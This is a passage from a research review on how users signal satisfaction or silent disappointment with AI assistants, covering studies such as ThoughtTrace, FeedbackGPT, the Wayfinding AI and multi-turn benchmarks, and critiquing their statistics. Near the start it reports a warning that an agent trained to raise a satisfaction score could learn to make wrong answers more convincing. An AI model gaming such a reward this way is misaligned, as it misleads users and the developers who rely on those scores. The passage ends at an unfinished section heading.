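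The programmers' agreement with Copilot averaged about 3.3 out of 4. Judged against two experts' assessments, Copilot's verdicts had an F1 score of only 0.381, and its choice of the relevant code scored 0.203. The 0.203 may be too high, because the precision and recall listed beside it, 0.151 and 0.142, give an F1 score of at most 0.147 if all three cover the same items. One participant strongly agreed with Copilot when it cited the code for resetting passwords as evidence for a requirement about creating them.

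The team also looked for what predicted satisfaction with a dialogue. Satisfaction was lower when replies were long and higher when they were proactive. It was also higher when Copilot supplied information in fewer turns, although the number of these turns was almost perfectly correlated with the dialogue's length. Task success was not in the final model, and the team concludes that being right did not predict satisfaction. That conclusion is too strong for 32 dialogues and 21 candidate predictors, especially as task success was the last predictor they removed. They have a better case when they warn developers that an agent trained to raise this satisfaction score could learn to make its wrong answers more convincing.

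## Users' own reports of what they thought and did not write

Chat logs and commits show what users did with an assistant's work, but not what they thought when they first read it or why they replied as they did. To find out, one team had people keep private notes while they chatted. An earlier team had ChatGPT users go through their past chats and mark the replies that had disappointed them.

### Private notes beside the messages

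For *ThoughtTrace* (2026), Jin, Li and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, MIT and Google Research recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Participants chose two everyday tasks and had ten minutes for each. They chatted with one of 20 models, from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 down to small open ones, without knowing which. They could click a button under any message they had sent to note why they sent it, or under any reply to note what they thought of it. The assistant never saw these notes.

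The dataset has 2,155 conversations with 17,058 turns and 10,174 notes. A message can have several notes, so at least 40% of the turns have none.

In the paper's main example, a user is flying to Brazil for a conference in April and asks what to prepare. In a private note, the user admits having little experience of foreign travel and worrying about forgetting something important. The assistant lists a passport, visas, tickets, a hotel, currency and suitable clothes. Privately, the user finds the list a helpful start but generic and cluttered, and objects that it ignores the conference. In the next message, the user mentions none of these complaints and asks for a checklist in three parts: before departure, packing and after landing.

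The assistant could have avoided one of these problems without asking anything, since the user had mentioned the conference in the first message. It would have had to ask to learn that the user was an inexperienced traveller. The clutter bothered the user only after they saw the list, and it is the only complaint that clearly influenced the next message. Someone reading a public log would probably take the request for a checklist as an extension of the task.

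### Mostly approval, and requirements that come later

GPT-5.4 sorted the notes into categories. Of the notes about replies, 72.2% expressed approval and 3.4% expressed approval with a reservation. The other 24.4% expressed dissatisfaction: 11.9% with what the reply included or left out, 6.4% with its style or layout, and 6.1% with its length or breadth.

Public logs give a very different impression because they contain little open praise. The models in those logs were weaker, but the notes suggest that praise is also rare because people who like a reply usually don't say so. A lack of praise is therefore poor evidence that a user is unhappy.

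There is no category for false statements, so a note about an error would have to count as a complaint about content. Each note also received only one label, although some contain both praise and criticism. For example, one person who wanted to learn the piano wrote a note that praised how realistic a reply was but complained about the number of bullet points.

The share of notes expressing approval rose from 67% at the start of conversations to 79% at the end. Jin and colleagues suggest that satisfaction improves as the conversation converges on acceptable replies. But people tend to stop once they have what they want, so the last reply would be the best liked even if the assistant never improved.

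The approval rate also varied by model, from about 55% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to more than 80% for Google's Gemma 4 26B and MiniMax M2.7. Those last two models were not among the strongest in the study, and they had only 35 and 50 users. gpt-oss-120b received the largest share of complaints about length and breadth. In a ten-minute task, users may judge a reply as much by how easy it is to read as by how good the advice is.

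In users' notes on why they sent a first request, 68% gave the motive for the task, and only 13% concerned their circumstances or constraints, or the content or style they wanted. These details accounted for 39% of the notes on task extensions and 48% of those on retries. This fits the principle of least collaborative effort, by which users state the task first and fill in the details once they see what is missing. Only about 1% of the notes described a change of goal, consistent with the small share of "mind changers" that Baumann and colleagues found among programmers.

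### The next message looks much the same either way

According to the paper, 57.0% of user messages extend the task and 2.9% retry it. These percentages include first requests, which cannot extend or retry a task. Among follow-up messages alone, 76% extend the task, 17% start a new one, 4% retry and 3% try a variation.

Jin and colleagues conclude that users rarely need to rephrase or retry. But GPT-5.4 labeled each message by comparing it with the user's previous one, without seeing the reply in between. It would have had trouble recognizing "put the stations back" as a repair, because the hydrologist had never asked the assistant to remove them. Its instructions also define an extension as a sign that the previous reply was "useful but not complete", which assumes part of what the notes should be used to test.

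The notes do allow that test. The table shows what users did after each kind of private reaction.

| Private reaction | Share of reactions | Next message extends the task | Next message retries it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | 72.2% | 80.6% | 1.3% |
| Approval with a reservation | 3.4% | 85.9% | 4.3% |
| Dissatisfied with content | 11.9% | 79.3% | 10.6% |
| Dissatisfied with style or layout | 6.4% | 71.6% | 8.1% |
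| Dissatisfied with length or breadth | 6.1% | 83.9% | 9.5% |

Users extended the task about as often after a reply they disliked as after one they liked. If the mix of reactions is the same for replies with and without a follow-up message, the table implies that 23.9% of extensions come after a disappointing reply. Of all replies, 24.4% are disappointing, so an extension is almost useless as a sign of whether the user was satisfied. This casts doubt on Shaikh and colleagues' use of extensions as a sign that a conversation is going well, and equally on any rule that treats them as complaints.

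A retry is much more informative. By the same calculation, 68% of retries follow a disappointing reply. But only about one disappointing reply in ten leads to a retry, so a developer who counted only retries would miss most of the dissatisfaction.

GPT-5.4 also rated how well users' messages conveyed their notes, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). The average was 3.22 for notes on users' reasons for sending the message and 2.00 for notes on their reactions to the previous reply, where 2 means a vague or incidental connection. Most reactions were approving, which makes the low score less concerning, since a user who likes a meal plan and asks for a shopping list doesn't need to mention liking the plan. A separate score for dissatisfied reactions would be more useful, but the paper doesn't give one.

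### How much silence tells

For a training experiment, Jin and colleagues counted cases of dissatisfaction in the same 1,985 conversations in two ways. The notes yielded 1,000, while GPT-5.4 found 450 when given only the replies and the users' next messages. Taken at face value, these counts mean that users express their dissatisfaction in 45% of cases.

This is enough for a rough estimate of how often users who don't complain are disappointed. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 replies and 240 of them disappoint. Users complain about 108 of those (45%) and let 132 pass. If users never seem to complain about the 760 replies that satisfied them, 892 replies draw no complaint, and about 15% of those (132) disappointed the user.

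This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after an observation. If *d* is the share of replies that disappoint and *c* the share of disappointed users who complain, then

P(disappointed | silent) = *d*(1 − *c*) / (*d*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *d*).

With *d* = 0.24 and *c* = 0.45, a silent user has about a 15% chance of being disappointed, compared with 24% for users overall. "Silent" here describes any user who doesn't complain, whether they carry on or leave.

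The result depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that every apparent complaint reflects real disappointment. In one conversation, an assistant suggests a quick meal to eat around a gym session and offers to adapt it for someone without a microwave. The user replies, "I don't currently have a microwave. Any other suggestions?" This sounds like an objection, but the user's private note expresses delight with the answer. If half of the apparent complaints were like this one, users would express only 22.5% of their disappointments, and 21% of the silent replies would be disappointing.

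The second assumption, that the two counts cover the same replies, is not quite true. A user can write a note about the last reply in a conversation, but there is no later message for GPT-5.4 to read. About a quarter of replies are the last in their conversation. If disappointment were spread evenly, only 750 of the 1,000 cases would have had a follow-up message, and users would have complained in 60% of those. The chance that a user who carried on without complaining was disappointed would then be 11%. But the search through messages included replies that had no note, so some of the 450 complaints may not correspond to any of the 1,000 cases. Both counts also left out texts of fewer than six words, such as "Too long".

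A range of 11 to 21% is therefore safer than a single figure. The rate also depends on the assistant and the task. With *c* at 45%, a user's silence multiplies the odds that the reply disappointed them by 0.55, whatever the starting odds. If half of all replies to one kind of request disappoint, 35% of those met with silence do too.

If each of four replies in a conversation has an independent 15% chance of disappointing the user without the user saying so, there is a 48% chance that at least one of them does. In practice, disappointments probably cluster in difficult conversations, which would lower that figure.

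### What disappointed ChatGPT users did next

An older study allows a partial check on the 45%. In *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people to mark the replies that had dissatisfied them in their ChatGPT conversations from the past 30 days and explain what they did about them. After removing unreliable entries, the team had 377 such replies, all from GPT-3.5, reported by 94 people.

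The most common complaint (32%) was that ChatGPT had misunderstood what the user wanted. Inaccuracy was less common (16%) but bothered people most, with an average severity of 6.5 out of 10. The next table shows how users responded.

| What the user did | Share of responses | How well it worked (1 to 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specified the request further | 38.4% | 6.0 |
| Nothing | 34.4% | – |
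| Pointed out or corrected an error, or asked about it | 15.3% | 4.2 |
| Repeated the request with little change | 9.4% | 4.0 |
| Changed the task or split it up | 2.5% | 5.2 |

Users who made their request more specific wrote things like "make it shorter" or added an instruction they had left out. Many of these messages would look like task extensions in a log, so even users who acted on their disappointment often left no obvious sign of it.

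Participants did nothing in 34% of all responses, but the average participant did nothing 47% of the time, because those who submitted many replies tended to act more often. If users do nothing about 47% of disappointments, the formula gives a 13% chance of disappointment after silence, close to the estimate from ThoughtTrace. The match may be partly luck, because people are more likely to remember a bad reply if they had to struggle with it, and acting on a disappointment isn't the same as recognizably complaining.

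The paper's figures for how often users solved the problem are inconsistent. It reports that users tried something in 66% of cases and that 58% of dissatisfactions "are resolved through tactics", which together would mean success in 38% of all cases. But it also puts the overall success rate at 28%, which would mean only 42% of attempts worked. Either way, most cases went unresolved. One user who gave up wrote, "I ended the conversation as I felt like there was no common understanding."

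Kim and colleagues also report that people who knew little about language models did nothing in 39% of responses, compared with 31% for more knowledgeable people. But this difference reverses when each person counts equally (44% and 47%), so it may come from a few people who submitted many replies. There is better evidence that the knowledgeable group pointed out errors more often, in 19% of responses compared with 6% for the other group.

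Saito and colleagues tested 12 methods of detecting dissatisfaction on 107 conversations from this dataset. One method, which looked for unusual messages, scored 20.0% when given only the latest message, barely above the 17.8% expected from guessing, and 32.8% when also given the user's previous message. A change in how a user writes, such as a drop from a full sentence to a single word, may be a sign of displeasure that the word itself doesn't express. But this method gained the most of the 12 from the earlier message, and the dataset was small, so its gain on new conversations would probably be smaller.

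### What note-taking and payment may have changed

Writing down a thought can change what a person does next. The ThoughtTrace participants knew they would have to explain each message, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led them to adopt clearer or more extreme opinions than they otherwise would have. Someone who has just written "too cluttered" in a private box may complain to the assistant less, because they feel less need to, or more, because they have worked out what to ask for. Researchers could test this by randomly giving half of the participants an interface without the note buttons and comparing the two groups' messages.

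The team asked participants to note "where and why you are satisfied or dissatisfied" and warned them that it would judge the quality of their notes. Conscientious participants may have looked for faults they would normally have ignored. If so, the 24% figure is too high for ordinary use, and some of the unspoken disappointments were too minor to mention.

Payment probably affected how long the conversations were. The study advertised about 20 minutes of work, and the platform rejected a few people who finished unusually quickly. A participant who got a perfect answer at once therefore had a reason to keep typing. This may partly explain why the median conversation had eight turns, compared with two in WildChat, and why so many messages extended the task. The tutorial used trip planning as its example, and travel accounts for 9.0% of the topics, compared with 1.1% in WildChat.

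Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by using conversations that people had held for their own purposes. But they paid participants £6 for two conversations that each contained a disappointing reply, plus £0.75 for each further one, so participants earned more by reporting more disappointments. They also had to recall feelings from up to a month earlier.

Neither method can capture a thought the user never had. If the hydrologist had kept notes, she might have written "nice and clear" beside the first chart, because she was reading it on her own screen.

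### Whether models can guess the notes

Jin and colleagues tested whether a model can infer users' notes from the conversation. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each wrote one sentence in the user's voice, giving either the user's reason for sending a message or their reaction to a reply. For reactions, the models also saw the user's next message if there was one. Another model then scored how closely each sentence matched the user's real note, from 1 (no match) to 5 (the same meaning).

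| | Reasons | Reactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| Average | 2.93 | 2.54 |

A score of 3 means the guess captured part of the note but not its core. GPT-5.4 scored the guesses of both Gemini and Claude, so it is fair to compare them on reactions, where Gemini leads. Different judges scored GPT-5.4's own guesses and may have been stricter or more lenient.

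These scores are better than they look against a maximum of 5, because the same words often fit several reasons and no guesser could always pick the right one. Suppose three reasons fit a message equally well, and a correct guess earns 5 points while a wrong but related one earns 2. The best possible guesser would then average 3, about what the models scored. With only two possible reasons, that average would be 3.5.

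One real message shows how hard it can be to infer what a user is thinking. After an explanation of a motorcycle's switches, a learner asked, "Is it a must for a riders licence". GPT-5.4 guessed that the learner wanted to know whether the licence test covers the switches. The learner's note mentions avoiding arrest and accidents while learning alone, and the judge gave the guess 1 point. Many people would have read the question as GPT-5.4 did, but an assistant that noticed the ambiguity could have asked what the learner meant.

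People aren't good at this task either. Psychologists have studied it since the 1990s as "empathic accuracy". *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* describes the method: one person reports what they were thinking at a particular moment, and another is scored on how closely they can describe that thought. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, judges gave each guess about a partner's thought 0, 1 or 2 points, and the men earned an average of 20% of the possible points. We can't conclude that the models read minds better than spouses do from their score of 2.93, which is 48% of the way from 1 to 5, because the scales differ and a user's message to an assistant usually reveals much of its purpose.

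Researchers could estimate a fair ceiling from the same conversations by asking other people to guess the notes, or by asking users to explain the same messages again a week later and scoring the second explanation against the first. They should also measure a floor, such as the score of a guesser that always writes "I liked how detailed this was". The paper doesn't report such a baseline, and it might do fairly well because 72% of reactions were approving.

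A user's private note isn't always the best guide to what helped them. One person asked for a three-day workout plan and got one, along with nutrition advice and other tips. Gemini guessed that the user was satisfied and scored 1, because the user had complained in the note about the unrequested nutrition advice. But in the next message, the user asked for a five-day diet of 2,200 calories, which was within the range given in that advice. An assistant that learned from the note instead of the message would leave out the advice next time rather than keep it.

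### From the thought to the next message

The same three models also tried to predict users' next messages. On a scale from 0 to 100, their predictions averaged 21.6 when they saw only the conversation and 30.6 when they also saw the user's notes. Claude's average rose the most, from 21.3 to 35.5. A score of 25 means a vague connection to the real message and 50 means a partial match, so even with the notes, the average prediction was closer to a vague connection than to a partial match.

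The notes helped the models predict a user's next message when the user acted on what they had noted. One participant asked for things to do in Paris, received about 1,500 words covering five days, and privately found this overwhelming. Without the note, the models expected the user to supply dates and interests or ask for more detail. With it, all three predicted a request for a short list. The user wrote, "i meant to say what are the top 3 things" to do, as if the original request had been at fault. Someone reading only the log could easily think the user was correcting their own mistake.

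The notes also sometimes misled the models. The piano learner complained about bullet points in a note but never to the assistant. Gemini was given the note and wrongly predicted that the learner would ask for ordinary paragraphs. Predicting a message therefore requires predicting which thoughts the user will bother to express.

The nine-point gain may overstate how much notes would add in general, because Jin and colleagues used only notes that a model had rated as informative. Participants could also write notes at any time, so some may have described their reaction to a reply after sending their next message, perhaps repeating that message's wording. The dataset records when each note was written, so the team could check this by repeating the test with only the notes written before the next message.

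### Training a model on the notes

Jin and colleagues then tested whether the notes make better training material than the messages. GPT-5.4 wrote an improved version of each disappointing reply, using either the user's private note or their next message as a guide. Shi and colleagues, among others, had already used follow-up messages in this way. The team trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to prefer the improved versions to the originals. They used direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely and the other less likely. They tested the trained model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests. GPT-4o acted as the judge, comparing the trained model's answers with those of a reference model.

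| Training material | Examples | Win rate, adjusted for style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22.5% |
| WildChat messages | 1,000 | 41.5% |
| ThoughtTrace messages | 450 | 43.6% |
| ThoughtTrace notes | 1,000 | 48.1% |

The notes did better than the messages from the same conversations by 4.5 percentage points, but they also supplied more than twice as many examples. The team deliberately kept this difference because finding more cases is one of the advantages of notes. Without a run on 450 notes, though, the experiment can't show that a note is a better guide than a message for rewriting a reply.

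Most of the improvement may have little to do with users' feedback. GPT-5.4 is far stronger than Qwen3.5-4B, and the small model could have learned a lot just from seeing GPT-5.4's answers ranked above weaker ones. A control run in which GPT-5.4 rewrote the same replies without any note or message would show how much of the improvement came from this. Arena-Hard measures how well a model answers demanding requests in general. To test whether the training helped with unstated goals, the team would have to give the model requests like the one about Brazil and ask the people who wrote them whether its first answer was closer to what they had in mind.

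## Experiments with people: better feedback and clarifying questions

The ThoughtTrace participants didn't share a lot of information that an assistant could have used. Developers can try to draw it out by making it easier for users to explain what is wrong with a reply, or by having the assistant ask. Researchers have tested both approaches with people.

### Why users give poor feedback

In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when a conversation with an assistant goes wrong. Eleven used assistants for complex tasks such as coding and research. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, mostly asked simpler questions.

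The most common complaint, from ten of the 16, was that the assistant lost track of the goal. People usually repeated or reworded the request, started a new chat or switched to another assistant. Several accepted a poor reply and fixed it themselves because that was faster, which would look like implicit acceptance in a log. Less experienced users often gave up, and some hadn't known they could give feedback.

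The team interpreted the interviews using four maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice said cooperative speakers follow. It derived one barrier to good feedback from each maxim, with failures on both sides of the conversation.

| Grice's maxim | Barrier | What the assistant does | What the user does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relation: be relevant | Common ground | Drifts away from the goal | Starts over or gives up |
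| Quality: be truthful | Verifiability | Makes things up | Skips the checking |
| Manner: be clear | Communication | Apologizes instead of asking what the user means | Can't put the problem into words |
| Quantity: say enough, but not too much | Informativeness | Leaves things out or makes unrequested changes | Writes "try again" |

The interviews don't show that there are exactly four barriers, because the first author coded every sentence by these four maxims. Sharma and colleagues also argue that each side's failures provoke the other's, which is plausible but based on what users remember. Some people may also have had no feedback to give yet. One held back because they were still learning from the assistant's reply.

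### An interface for more precise feedback

Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, which looks like ChatGPT but has seven extra tools. Users can highlight a passage and attach a comment, undo a step, compare two versions side by side, reuse a stored instruction or ask how the assistant interpreted their feedback. Another tool suggests improvements to a message before the user sends it. In the "Feedback Huddle", the assistant asks short questions to turn a vague reaction into a clear instruction.

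Twenty people each wrote two texts that drew on their own experience, such as a fellowship application. They used ChatGPT for one and FeedbackGPT for the other, in random order, for at least 20 minutes each. The researchers coded every message that contained feedback. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Share of feedback messages that… | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT | Difference in points (95% interval) |
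| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refer to the goal | 32% | 58% | +26 (5 to 47) |
| Say what to change | 66% | 91% | +25 (16 to 34) |
| Are clearly worded | 78% | 85% | +7 (−10 to 24) |

Twenty people are enough to show that users said more precisely what to change, since even the low end of that interval is a large gain. The gain in references to the goal could be anywhere from slight to enormous. The results for how clear the feedback was are consistent with either a big improvement or a decline, so the paper's conclusion that vague feedback persisted describes only this sample.

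Two people restarted their conversation with ChatGPT and nobody did with FeedbackGPT. If restarts were equally likely with either system, both restarts would happen with ChatGPT one time in four, so this is hardly evidence of a difference between the systems.

The average feedback message grew from 242 to 585 characters. But FeedbackGPT adds the highlighted passages to the user's message, and the paper doesn't say whether the count includes them, so participants may have typed much less. The highlighting also helps explain why the feedback became more precise, because a comment attached to a sentence already identifies what the user wants changed.

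Better feedback didn't lead to measurably better results. Participants rated the quality of their texts at 3.87 out of 5 with ChatGPT and 3.91 with FeedbackGPT, and their productivity at 3.63 and 3.65. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them. The test also provided little evidence about the interviewees' main complaint, that the assistant drifts from the goal, because this happened in fewer than 4% of turns with either system.

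With a similar tool for charts, the hydrologist could have circled the gridlines and written "too busy", and the assistant would probably have left her two stations alone. But she would have had no reason to mention the lecture hall unless the assistant asked where she planned to show the chart.

### An assistant that asks about the user's situation

People with a health question often don't know which details matter. Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google therefore developed the Wayfinding AI, a version of Gemini that asks about the person's situation (*Towards Better Health Conversations*, 2025). They tested successive versions in four studies where people asked their own health questions.

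| Study | People | What they compared | What they preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | An immediate answer with questions, or at least four turns of questions before an answer | 8 preferred to wait for the answer |
| 2 | 11 | The Wayfinding AI or ordinary Gemini | 6 the Wayfinding AI, 3 ordinary Gemini |
| 3 | 12 | Questions below the answer, or in a separate column | 6 the separate column, 4 the single one |
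| 4 | 130 | The Wayfinding AI with two columns, or ordinary Gemini | Mixed |

Nearly everyone answered the assistant's questions in the first study, but only one person in ten did in the second, largely because the questions were scattered through long responses. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". In a log, these people would seem to have chosen not to answer, but some hadn't noticed the questions or hadn't realized that the assistant could use a reply.

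*Towards better health conversations* (Schaekermann and Sayres, 2025), Google's summary of the project, describes the final version, which asks up to three questions per turn in one column and gives its best answer so far in the other. In a direct comparison with ordinary Gemini, the 130 participants preferred this version for helpfulness, tailoring, understanding of their goal and the relevance of its questions. The preference for its questions is unsurprising, because 90% of ordinary Gemini's first replies contained none. Participants had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, reaching their goal or which assistant they would choose next time.

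So people liked being asked questions, but they didn't clearly want to use the same assistant again. The study didn't test whether the questions led to more accurate medical information, and it can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the new layout.

The questions changed what users wrote next. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the messages in the 231 conversations that participants chose to share. Users of the Wayfinding AI answered questions far more often, with messages such as "I enjoy walking". Users of ordinary Gemini more often asked for more detail, changed the subject or left early. The paper shows these proportions in a flow diagram but gives no percentages.

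What happened to unprompted clarifications is less clear. The paper says that users of ordinary Gemini "elaborated" more, and describes this as volunteering information. But its instructions to the classifier define elaboration as asking for more detail about something the assistant has said, and put unprompted clarifications in a separate category. The paper's example of elaboration, "what sleep medications are non habit forming?", is a question, although it also reveals a preference. The result therefore doesn't show that people volunteer more about themselves when the assistant doesn't ask.

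Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 4.96 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with ordinary Gemini, counting a message and its reply as one turn. Other conversations averaged 3.43 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 4.44 with Gemini, though that difference could be due to chance.

One conversation from the first study shows that clarifying questions can bring out useful information, but that users may not answer them all. A man asked only for the normal range of platelets, the blood cells that help with clotting. The assistant asked for his own count, his symptoms, and any conditions or medication. He gave his count, 642,000, which is above the normal range, and ignored the rest. Only after several more rounds did he mention that he took hydroxyurea, a drug that lowers the count. The assistant then asked twice whether he had a diagnosis. He never answered, although the study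 lists his topic as essential thrombocytosis, a disorder that raises the count. The assistant also told him that his count was rising, and he had to explain that it had fallen.

Nothing in his first message hinted at the high count or the drug, so the assistant had to ask. But when it asked three questions at once, he tended to answer only one, and it misunderstood one of his answers.

### People check less after answering questions

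Clarifying questions can also change how carefully people read the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, for example whether they wanted to install the lock themselves.

The researchers assembled the answers from prepared paragraphs to control the faults. One of each participant's three answers met all the stated requirements. The other two each broke one requirement, for instance by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

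| | No questions | Two questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Answers that drew a request based on personal preference | 19% | 11% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The questions led people to accept more answers, but didn't make them better at telling correct answers from faulty ones. Acceptance rose by 15 points for correct answers and 13 for faulty ones. Some of the rise was justified, because without questions the assistant had picked a preference at random and its answers suited people less well.

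Participants were most likely to miss a fault on a subject they had just answered a question about. They accepted 60% of the answers with such a fault, compared with 43% when the fault concerned something else. They may have felt the subject was settled, or liked a paragraph that reflected their own choice. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Both groups received the same number of faulty answers, but good questions should also prevent some faults in ordinary use. If these acceptance rates held in ordinary use, the questions would have to prevent at least a quarter of faulty answers to keep users from accepting more of them than they would without questions (0.39 / 0.52 = 0.75). Asking about preferences wouldn't prevent faults like the late lock, because the user had already stated the deadline.

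The experiment also gives unusually direct evidence on whether acceptance means agreement. At the end, Zheng and colleagues explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time when they said they had noticed the fault, and 90% of the time when they said they had only suspected a problem. These figures imply that participants later reported noticing or suspecting a problem in about half of the faulty paragraphs they had left unchanged.

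The true share is probably below half, because people who have just heard about a fault can easily think they suspected it earlier. Participants also had little reason to insist on changes, since nobody was going to buy the lock. Still, people can evidently accept a reply while privately doubting it.

People who approve a suggestion may not have thought about it much. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), people wrote down why they accepted or rejected an AI's suggestions for a text. When they accepted a suggested data source, they gave a vague endorsement ten times and said that the source suited the proposal only twice.

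### Who introduced each requirement

An assistant also adds things the user never asked for. To measure this, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) built a tool called CoTrace, described in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*. It uses a language model to work out what a conversation is meant to produce and break that into requirements, the smallest conditions that someone could check separately. One requirement for a travel plan might be "include a rest stop after lunch".

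CoTrace then splits each message into single actions and records which action created, revised or deleted each requirement. It also looks for indirect influence, such as when a traveler sees a crowded itinerary and asks for a shorter day. The traveler created that requirement, but the assistant's draft prompted it. The team checked the labels manually and found them more than 90% accurate.

In 638 conversations from five public chat services, users mostly set the direction and assistants filled in details. Assistants did 11 to 26% of the overall work of shaping goals, depending on the type of task, but they introduced 33% of the individual requirements in writing tasks, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis.

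In a separate collection of sessions with more autonomous agents, the agents introduced only 5 to 18% of the requirements for the same kinds of task. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents leave more decisions to users, because an agent can make a choice by acting on it, and CoTrace may then find no stated requirement to count.

The study also helps explain why users add requirements late. The team examined 30 requirements that users had created under the assistant's influence, and 60% followed a draft or other material from the assistant. This fits the idea that people discover what they want by seeing a first attempt, although a draft can also remind them of something they already wanted.

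To see whether people notice the assistant's additions, the team had ten people plan a trip with an assistant and then look at CoTrace's analysis of the conversation. Nine discovered something they had missed. One said, "although I agree with the final outputs, I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

The ratings are less clear. After seeing the analysis, participants lowered their estimate of their own part in carrying out the task by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. But they rated the assistant's part in shaping the goals 0.4 points lower on average, so the analysis didn't generally persuade them that the assistant had steered them more than they thought. Individual ratings of the assistant's part in shaping the goals moved by an average of 1.6 points, some up and some down, which suggests that people had only a vague idea of it to begin with. The study had no comparison group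 that only reread the conversation, and the team acknowledges that CoTrace's scores may have swayed the participants.

The participant who hadn't made the "micro decisions" agreed with the result only after a second look. At the time, this person had accepted choices without knowing there was anything to decide. To measure how common this is, researchers could show people each requirement the assistant introduced and ask whether they had noticed it and whether they would keep it. If people would keep nearly all of them, implicit acceptance would be a fair guide to what they want, even when they hadn't considered the details.

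### When a question is worth the user's time

None of these experiments compared better feedback tools directly with clarifying questions, and FeedbackGPT includes both. The evidence on effort favors questions, at least easy ones. Of the participants Zheng and colleagues asked, only 17% agreed that answering the questions took extra effort. But these participants only had to choose between two prepared options, which is much less work than describing symptoms or commenting on a draft.

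Whether an assistant's questions annoy people seems to depend on how useful the questions are. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, had two annotators compare pairs of simulated customer-service conversations. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators usually found the one whose questions were less useful more tiring. In one useless question, the assistant asked a customer to confirm their only order. The length of the questions made little difference. However, the annotators only read the questions and didn't have to answer them.

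The timing of questions also matters, and people react to them differently. In *EgoAsk* (2026), a household robot asked people where their belongings should go. Some found its questions disruptive while they were tidying, and one enjoyed the chat. An assistant can also make its contributions easy to ignore. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers carried on without opening 58% of the 1,100 suggestions an AI offered. They hadn't read those suggestions, so their silence can't be used to judge the quality.

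Sometimes the assistant should simply go ahead. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats the choice as a comparison of costs, in which acting at once may be best if the user can easily correct the result. But users can correct only what they notice. Suppose the assistant's guess is wrong with probability *p*, and the user notices a wrong guess with probability *u*. If correcting it costs *c* and an unnoticed mistake costs *h*, the expected cost of guessing is

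*p*(*uc* + (1 − *u*)*h*).

A question is worth asking if it burdens the user less than this, assuming the answer settles the matter. Better feedback tools reduce *c*, but they don't help with mistakes the user never notices. Questions reduce *p*, though the experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that they may also reduce *u* for the remaining mistakes.

Suppose the assistant has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong label size for the hydrologist's chart. Answering a question would take her 10 seconds, and correcting the chart would take 20. If she is sure to notice a bad choice, guessing would take 6 seconds of her time on average, so the assistant should just draw the chart. But suppose there is a 10% chance that she won't notice a bad choice until she is in the lecture hall, which would be as bad as losing ten minutes. Guessing would then be as bad as losing about 23 seconds on average,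 so the assistant should ask. It doesn't need to ask about the line colors, because she would see at once if two looked alike.

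## Tests with scripted and simulated users

Zheng and colleagues needed 180 people to compare two versions of one assistant. Simulated users are much cheaper, and researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations for about $5,000, or less than three cents each. Testers also know exactly what a simulated user wants because they wrote it down, but the simulated user may not behave like a person.

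### One request spread over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces, which they call shards. They used GPT-4o to draft the splits, then checked and edited them.

In one of the maths problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target of 60 and the melting rate in separate messages.

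GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sees all the pieces and chooses the one that best fits the conversation, such as one that answers the assistant's question, then rewords it slightly. It reveals at most one piece per message, and the assistant isn't told that more are coming. Software grades each answer the assistant attempts. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out, and the assistant is scored on its best answer. This favours the assistant, which gets several tries instead of one.

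The team compared these conversations with two controls. In one, the assistant received the original instruction in a single message. In the other, it received all the pieces at once as a bulleted list, which let the team check whether splitting and rewording the instruction had lost any information. They ran each instruction ten times per condition on 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows scores out of 100, averaged over the models.

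| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one list | One piece per message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Commands to other software | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Maths problems | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Captions for tables | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries of documents | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Models' scores fell by an average of 39% when the instruction arrived piece by piece, but by only 5% when the pieces arrived together in a list. The paper's introduction also describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which would be a loss of 28%, but the detailed results support the 39% figure.

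### Why the assistants went wrong

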